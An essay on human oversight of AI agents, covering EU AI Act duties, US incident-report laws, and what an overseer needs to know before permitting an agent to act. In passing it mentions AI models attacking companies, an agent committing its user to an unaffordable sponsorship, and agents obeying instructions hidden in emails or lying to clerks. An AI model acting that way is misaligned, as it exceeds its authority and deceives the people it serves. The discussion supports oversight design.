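Under Article 86, a person has the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a system in one of the listed areas other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Other laws may limit this right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent one.

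A rejected applicant might learn that the system ranked her 40th out of 50, that the company interviewed only the top ten, and that lack of experience was the main reason. This explanation could satisfy Article 86 without being explanatory knowledge in the full sense, since it doesn't establish that more experience would have changed the result. The stated reason might also be wrong if it came from the model's own account. The company could check by rerunning the application with more years of experience, if it had kept the full application and the same version of the system. Article 12 doesn't expressly require it to keep either, and the Act requires deployers to keep the automatic records for only six months unless another law provides otherwise.

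Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the main deadline for systems in the eight areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Articles 12, 13 and 14 will therefore apply to the ranking system from that date. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

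It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the other three. Even if it does, it may have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. The amendment left the duty of human oversight unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

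### Incident reports

Two American states require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

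An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to establish the cause, which would often be impossible in the 15 days allowed. Anthropic gave a first explanation of why its models had attacked real companies, then withdrew it less than two months later. Reporting the facts quickly is more realistic and lets others begin to investigate.

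### Rules by moment and kind of knowledge

| Rule | Moment | Knowledge involved |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of authority | Before | The range of permitted acts, with little prediction of any one act |
| Ratification | After | The material facts of the act, sometimes including the reason for it |
| Mistake in *Quoine* | From programming until the contract | Prediction of a kind of mistake |
| Model law, Article 8 | Not fixed | What the user could have predicted, and what the other party should have known about it |
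| AI Act, Article 13 | Before | Prediction, with some help towards explanation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Designed before, used during | Prediction, and understanding of the output |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Recorded during, mostly used after | Facts that can support an explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | After | A limited explanation of one decision |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act incident reports | After | The facts of the incident |

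None of these rules requires bounding knowledge. A limit on authority forbids acts without preventing them, so it is not a bound. A bookkeeper with authority to spend 5,000 euros can still sign an order for 50,000, and apparent authority may oblige the company to pay. The invoice agent's payment limit is stronger because the software blocks any payment above it.

But that limit covers only payments. An agent that can write to suppliers could commit the company to a debt of 50,000 euros without making a payment, as the agent in the Davos case agreed to a sponsorship its user couldn't afford. The company can reduce this risk by taking away the agent's access to email. If the agent needs email, the company can agree with its suppliers in advance that only orders signed by a clerk are valid. Article 7 of the model law gives effect to such agreements, and a supplier who accepted those terms could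 hardly claim to have believed that the agent's email was enough.

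## Which knowledge must come first and which can wait

The law requires different knowledge at different times, but it doesn't settle how much an overseer should know before letting an AI system act. One position is that the overseer must be able to predict the action. Another is that the overseer must understand the mechanism behind it. A more permissive position requires only that the worst case be acceptable.

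### Whether an overseer must predict the action

The argument for prediction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To permit an action responsibly, an overseer must weigh the good and the harm it may do.
2. An overseer can weigh these only by predicting what the system will do.
3. Therefore, an overseer must be able to predict the action before permitting it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It wants states to rule out any whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. They also point out that a system's hardware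 and software limit what it can do, however unpredictable it is.

This reply challenges the second premise, because an overseer can limit the possible loss instead of predicting what the system will do. Suppose the company gives an agent a prepaid card with 100 euros a month for stationery. The finance director doesn't know whether the agent will buy pens or paper, and doesn't need to, since the company can lose at most 100 euros a month.

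But a bound limits only the harm. If the agent wasted the 100 euros every month, the company could tolerate the loss but would have no reason to keep using the agent. The director still needs some grounds for expecting useful stationery to arrive, which is a prediction of the outcome, though it can be rough. The second premise is therefore true of the good an action may do, but a tight enough bound can replace a forecast of the harm.

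Someone who grants authority over acts that nobody has listed can still weigh the permission as a whole. The director, for example, can compare a year of automatic payments with a year of manual ones without considering any particular invoice. The first premise therefore need not conflict with the law, which allows such grants.

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a method from climate science that shows where a bound helps. It divides a risk into the hazard, what is exposed to it, how vulnerable those things are, and how people can respond. For the invoice agent, the hazard is a wrong or fraudulent payment, and the exposure is the money the agent can reach. The company is vulnerable because a clerk may believe a false email, and it can respond by checking the accounts. A daily limit reduces the exposure without making the agent more predictable.

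### Whether an overseer must understand the mechanism

An overseer who can predict an agent's behaviour in tests may still worry about conditions that the tests left out. This worry leads to a second argument:

1. In use, the system will meet conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Success in tests doesn't justify trust in untested conditions.
3. Only an understanding of the mechanism justifies such trust.
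4. Therefore, an overseer must understand the mechanism before permitting the system to act.

Bridges show why the argument is attractive. Engineers know how steel and concrete behave under stress, so they can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load even if nobody has built one like it.

An overseer could try to avoid the first premise by letting the system act only in tested conditions. A hospital can do this fairly well with a program that reads one kind of scan from one kind of machine. It is harder with an agent that reads email, because no one can list in advance everything suppliers might write. The company could send a clerk every invoice that arrives in a new format, but an invoice in a familiar format may still contain a new trick.

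Medicine provides the best-known objection to the third premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They trusted these drugs because patients improved, and for newer drugs they rely on randomised trials. A wrong theory about a mechanism can also do more harm than admitted ignorance. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

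The analogy has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. The world can also change around an algorithm. In their example, a program learns that patients from a district with a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep overestimating the risk to residents.

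Unlike aspirin, an invoice agent also faces thieves who look for its weaknesses. Antibiotics are a closer comparison, because bacteria evolve resistance to them. Doctors keep testing which antibiotics still work, and an overseer can do the same with an agent. The medical analogy therefore supports letting an agent act without knowing how it works only if the testing continues.

### Trust based on reliability

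Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the medical practice into a theory of trust, which they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if a process that usually gives trustworthy results produced it. The doctor doesn't need to see inside the program, but does need evidence of its reliability, which can come from four sources. For the invoice agent, these might be:

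- **Verification and validation.** The developer compares the agent's choices with the known answers to old invoices and with what happens in practice.
- **Robustness analysis.** The developer changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the typeface, and sees whether the payments stay the same.
- **A record of use.** The company collects the agent's successes and failures, including those at other firms.
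- **Expert judgement.** An accountant decides whether the tests cover the mistakes that matter.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that tools for explaining an algorithm only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the explanation is correct, and the tool may be as hard to inspect as the algorithm. The natural language autoencoder has this problem, since it is made from two copies of a language model and some of what it writes is false. The problem is less serious when people can check an explanation by experiment, as the company's developer did by adding a supplier number to an invoice.

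Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma say reliability doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. More importantly, Durán and Jongsma's theory doesn't fully answer the second premise, because a robustness analysis covers more conditions than an ordinary test but still only those that somebody thought to try.

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a program reliably warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The warning doesn't determine which risk to take, so a doctor has to decide. With the invoice agent, nobody makes a decision between the output and the action. That difference may be why a review by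 Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against opaque medical systems in general.

Some writers go further and call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer an understandable system to a more accurate one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend this preference in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system even if it is less accurate. A more accurate system may then save nobody because clinicians don't use it.

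The cost of insisting on an understandable system also depends on how easily people can catch its errors. Suppose a simple program that anyone can read would misdirect three payments a month, and the invoice agent would misdirect one. If each error costs 2,000 euros, the simple program costs 4,000 euros more a month. But if its errors always involve suppliers with similar names, a clerk can hold those invoices back, and the simple program becomes the better choice.

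### Relying on people and animals we can't explain

The company would hire a human bookkeeper without understanding her brain. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people shouldn't demand more transparency from medical AI than from human decision-makers, whose decisions are also hard to inspect. We usually accept the reasons people give afterwards, although those reasons may be wrong.

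The comparison is fair, but it leaves out much of what an employer knows about a bookkeeper. She will probably make the same kinds of mistakes as other people. She has a reputation to protect, and she would wonder about an invoice from a supplier whom the police had just arrested. Knowing this gives her employer a rough explanation of her behaviour. Most companies also limit what she can do, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. We usually trust people, then, because we partly understand them and partly limit what they can do. An AI agent may need tighter limits because people understand it less.

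*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) compares advanced military AI with animals in combat roles. A dog handler can learn when a dog will obey and when it will panic, even if the handler can't explain the dog's mind. Wood argues that a soldier who knows when a system will and won't work may likewise know enough to use it responsibly. Explanations mostly help the engineers who design the system or find its faults. They may even make soldiers careless if a system seems safe because it can explain itself.

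This division of labour weakens the conclusion of the argument from mechanism. Somebody may need to know how the invoice agent works to repair it, but that person needn't be the finance director. The argument's second premise still holds, because the record of a dog or an agent is weak evidence of how it will behave in truly new situations. An overseer without a reliable account of the mechanism must keep the system out of those situations or limit the harm it can do in them.

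### Whether an acceptable worst case is enough

If a limit on harm works even in untested conditions, it may seem that an overseer needs nothing else:

1. An overseer may permit a system to act if the worst it could do is acceptable.
2. A bound shows the worst the system could do.
3. Therefore, a bound with an acceptable worst case is enough to justify permission.

The argument fits the stationery card well, but many useful systems have effects that are hard to confine. An agent that balances a power grid needs the authority to move large amounts of electricity, and limits strict enough to rule out every blackout may also prevent it from doing its job. Autonomous weapons raise the same problem. Commanders can restrict where a weapon operates and for how long, but it can still kill the wrong person within those limits.

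A defender of the argument could reply that such a system should act only in small steps, each with an acceptable worst case. This works if somebody can stop the system between steps. When a power grid needs a response within a second, nobody can intervene in time, so the overseer has to rely partly on prediction. People already accept many activities on these terms. For example, any car journey could kill someone, but drivers set out because they expect to arrive safely. An acceptable worst case is therefore not always necessary.

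The second premise is true only of harms that the bound covers. The payment limit can't stop the invoice agent from lying to a clerk. Restricting what the agent may write removes many opportunities for deception, but an agent that advises or negotiates needs to write freely. For such an agent, "the worst it could do" covers only the harms that someone managed to specify.

Small harms can also add up even when each stays within the limits. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to pay their suppliers, and each has decided it could survive losing 200,000 euros between checks. A thief who finds one email that fools the model could attack them all in the same week and take up to 200 million euros. No director accepted that combined loss, and a bank or insurer that serves many of these companies might not survive it. Within a single company, a supplier who adds 50 euros to every bill may never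 trigger a limit or attract an accountant's attention.

To limit the total as well as each action, the company could set a yearly budget for unexplained losses and suspend the agent when losses exceed it. A limit across 1,000 companies requires someone who can see the losses at all of them, such as the model's developer or a regulator.

Someone must also decide what counts as acceptable. The company may be able to afford a wrong payment that leaves a small supplier without money for wages. Blanchard and colleagues propose that the people affected by autonomous weapons should help decide how much risk to accept, through discussion in a forum of many interested parties, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. The company could do something similar on a small scale by asking its suppliers how long they can wait for a late payment.

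### What an explanation is for after the action

None of these arguments shows that every overseer needs an explanation before the system acts. After a mistake, an explanation serves several purposes that a forecast or a bound can't.

An explanation helps with repair. Once the developer found that a missing supplier number had caused the payment to Hanson Print, the company knew what to add. Without an explanation, it could only have changed things at random and tested again. Even a partial explanation can be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate an algorithm's reasoning can improve users' working understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

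An explanation also helps an overseer decide whether to renew the permission. If similar names caused the mistake, the director can keep the agent and hold back a few invoices. If the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a supplier's email, anyone could send another one like it, so the director should probably suspend the agent. If nobody can find the cause, the director can't tell which situation the company is in, so an unexplained mistake is a reason for tighter limits than an explained one.

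Assigning blame also requires an explanation, but it depends more on what people did than on what happened inside the model. According to Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, investigators of an attack with an autonomous weapon need to understand why the system behaved as it did, and must also consider whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. The last two questions concern what people knew and did before the attack, so a good explanation of the system's behavior can't make up for careless preparation.

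### What decision-makers owe to the people affected

The people affected by a decision may also have a claim to an explanation, whether or not it helps the overseer. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh treats this claim as a moral right and not only a legal one. Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose a tolerable burden.

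The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and find their way through an institution's rules. People need to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns what crime he is charged with, so he can't defend himself or work out how he could have avoided arrest. The right applies mainly to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and that have power over important parts of their lives, such as welfare offices and courts.

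Vredenburgh thinks the explanation people are owed usually includes the general rules behind decisions, the reasons for those rules, and information about what tends to bring about the results the rules reward, but not the exact causes of one decision.

For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 13,000 dollars in three months and nothing in the other nine. The system would credit her with 500 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no work and was entitled to help. Anyone who knew this general method could see why it was unfair to seasonal workers, without a record of how the computer had processed any individual case.

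The right also affects when the knowledge is needed. An overseer may be able to wait for an explanation until something has gone wrong, but a person who has to plan around a rule needs to know it beforehand. For example, a student needs to know a university's entry requirements while she can still choose her qualifications, before it rejects her.

*No right to an explanation* disputes claims of this kind, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Vredenburgh also considers that a simple explanation may be inaccurate and an accurate one too complicated to use. She proposes giving people high-level rules and free access to experts. This seems realistic for a welfare formula. For a large neural network, however, the high-level rule may come from a simpler model that only imitates the network, and it may be wrong about the person who asks. An institution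 that owes people its rules therefore has a reason to make important decisions with a system that actually follows them.

The unpaid supplier has a weaker claim under this argument, because selling leaflets to one company is usually voluntary. The supplier mainly needs to know that the payment went elsewhere and when the money will come. If a welfare office used the same agent to pay benefits, the people receiving them would have a much stronger claim.

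### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm that a learning machine causes when neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled what it did. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, nobody seems to be responsible for such harm.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for using machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. A doctor knows enough about a scanner's use and limits to be responsible for relying on it. The comparison works best for familiar failures, because AI agents, unlike scanners, sometimes take actions that surprise their makers.

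Spazian and colleagues describe this difficulty as a paradox of "known unknowns". It may not be possible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they couldn't specifically have anticipated. Yet all autonomous systems fail, so anyone who uses one has some reason to anticipate harm, even without knowing when or how it will come. Holland Michel, the author of an earlier study of such failures, calls them "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in UNIDIR's announcement of it. (UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.)

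The paradox is less troubling if people are responsible for what they permit an AI system to do, rather than for each action it takes. A finance director who set no payment limit is to blame for that, even if nobody could have predicted which email would fool the agent. A gap remains when people took every reasonable precaution and the harm took a form nobody had thought of. No one is to blame then, though the victim may still deserve compensation.

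### Meaningful human control and military AI

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, partly to close this gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) include two moral aims among the purposes of such control: helping to hold people accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. Governments have not yet agreed on how much human involvement this requires.

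The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts their own moral role.

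The invoice agent shows that a bound can fall short of this standard. The payment limit applies whether or not the company owes the money, yet that is what matters most to the company. A system could therefore stay within every limit and still fail the tracking condition. Tracing depends more on the finance director, who set the limits and read the test results, than on a clerk who only presses "approve". It requires some knowledge before the action, because nobody can accept responsibility for what a system can and cannot do by learning about it after an accident.

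People debating military AI often treat prediction and explanation as a pair. UNIDIR (2021), in its summary of Holland Michel's report *The Black Box, Unlocked*, states the common view that AI should do what we expect, and for intelligible reasons. Drawing on the same report, Spazian and colleagues warn that both qualities depend on the people using a weapon and on its surroundings, as well as on the weapon itself. A system that is predictable over open sea may therefore not be predictable in a city.

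People disagree about how much explanation the law should demand. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* supports a legal requirement that would prohibit some kinds of system and help courts judge the use of others. Wood would put more effort into training soldiers and AI systems to work together. They differ partly because Wood is mainly concerned with a soldier who must decide whether to use a weapon, while a court must judge the attack later.

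Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In the law of war, a discriminating attack is directed at military targets and not at civilians. A weapon that reliably did this would seem to meet the requirement whether or not its operators could explain each choice. But a test record alone can't show that the weapon will remain reliable when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The argument from mechanism is therefore strongest here, where conditions change quickly and mistakes kill people.

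### When later knowledge can replace earlier knowledge

An overseer can sometimes permit an action first and learn about it afterwards. This is reasonable only if any harm would be detectable, limited and reversible.

An overseer cannot learn about a harm afterwards if nobody notices it. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a program that exaggerates the danger of tumours. Surgeons remove a tumour that would never have hurt the patient, the patient recovers, and everyone thinks the program saved a life. Reviewing such cases one by one would not reveal the mistake, but a randomised trial could, because it compares patients who had the treatment with similar patients who did not. Wrongly rejected job applicants are similarly hard to detect because the company never sees how well they would have worked.

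The harm must also stay limited until somebody detects it and stops the system. If a system can do at most *c* of harm a day, and people need *T* days to notice and intervene, the total is at most

*c* × *T*.

For the invoice agent, this gives the 200,000 euros between checks. The figure holds only if the accountant recognises a wrong payment and can switch the agent off. If the accountant only files the list, *T* has no upper limit.

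An action can be reversible in the sense that people can undo it, as when a programmer restores a deleted file from a backup. It can also be reversible in the sense that they can compensate for the harm. A company that sends a bank transfer to the wrong account can't count on getting the money back, but it can still pay the right supplier, with interest if necessary, and bear the loss itself. Compensation is enough for many financial mistakes, but not for a death or the publication of a secret.

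The three conditions interact, because slow detection can turn a reversible harm into an irreversible one. For example, a supplier can easily recover from a payment that is two days late, but may go bankrupt if the company takes two months to notice the mistake.

### A decision about the invoice agent

The finance director now has two limits on the agent's losses. The test of 600 invoices supports an upper limit of about one wrongful payment a month, or 2,000 euros on average, from ordinary mistakes. The test did not include a thief taking control of the agent, but the verified payment software limits the loss between checks to 200,000 euros even if that happens.

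Suppose it costs the company 15 euros in staff time to pay an invoice by hand, or 3,000 euros a month for 200 invoices. The agent costs 300 euros a month, so it saves 2,700. Even if it makes as many mistakes as the test allows, the company is still 700 euros a month better off. (This ignores the mistakes that staff make, which would strengthen the case for the agent.)

The director must then consider the worst case. Let *W* be the largest possible loss between checks, *R* the largest loss the company could survive, *M* the monthly margin after ordinary mistakes, and *q* the monthly probability of losing the full *W*. The agent is worth using only if

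*W* ≤ *R* and *q* × *W* ≤ *M*.

If the company would go bankrupt after losing 150,000 euros, the agent fails the first condition, however unlikely the theft is. If the company could survive the loss, the second condition requires *q* to be at most 700/200,000, or 0.35% a month, which is about one such theft in 24 years.

No test can establish this, because by the rule of three the company would need about 860 months, or more than 70 years, without a theft. The director can guess *q* from reports of fraud at other firms, but the guess will be poor. Reducing *W* is easier. The table uses assumed costs of 100 euros a month in late fees for a lower daily limit, and 10 euros each for 17 extra checks a month.

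| Arrangement | Worst case between checks | Monthly margin | Theft must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 a day, checked every five working days | 200,000 euros | 700 euros | once in 24 years |
| 25,000 a day, checked every five working days | 125,000 euros | 600 euros | once in 17 years |
| 40,000 a day, checked every evening | 40,000 euros | 530 euros | once in 6 years |

Checking every evening looks best. It reduces the margin by about a quarter but makes the decision depend much less on an unknown probability. A company that could survive losing 40,000 euros, and expects a successful theft less than once every six years, can reasonably switch the agent on.

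The director doesn't need to know how the model works to make this decision, but should decide in advance what would end the permission. If the agent really made one wrongful payment a month on average, and the mistakes were independent, it would make four or more in only about 2% of months. Four in one month would be strong evidence that the test underestimated the error rate, and the company should suspend the agent until it knows why. It should also suspend the agent after a single payment to an account that nobody can identify, because that may be the start of a theft.

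### The same decision when the harm is irreversible

Suppose the company also makes dyes and wants an agent to release treated wastewater into a river. The agent would read the laboratory results and open a valve 200 times a month. It made no mistakes in a test of 600 releases, so its failure rate has the same upper limit of 0.5%, which would be one bad release a month. A bad release could kill fish or poison someone who drinks from the river.

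The calculation for the invoices doesn't apply to a release of water into the river. The company can't make up for a death with its savings, and the people downstream gain nothing from the agent. Checking the river every evening would show that something had gone wrong, but the company couldn't bring the water back, so the check could only help prevent the next release.

Better testing is unlikely to be enough. If the company wanted less than a 5% chance of any bad release in ten years, it would need about 1.4 million clean trials, or nearly 600 years of releases. The agent therefore needs a safeguard that prevents each bad release, since limiting the number between checks would still allow some. For example, a separate device could keep the valve shut unless two sensors indicate that the water is clean. Engineers could verify the device without understanding the language model, but they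 would have to understand the sensors and know which poisons the sensors can't detect. In this case, the overseer needs to know how the safeguard works before the agent acts.

The company could also change the action to give itself more time. If the agent released the water into a holding tank, a technician could test it before it reached the river. The company could then detect and reverse a mistake by the agent, and learn from it much as it would from a wrong payment. Opening the tank would still be irreversible, so the company should not also let the agent do that.

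If the company can afford neither the tank nor the sensors, the agent should only propose releases. A technician who approved them from a screen might miss most of the dangerous ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. She should sample the water and open the valve herself.
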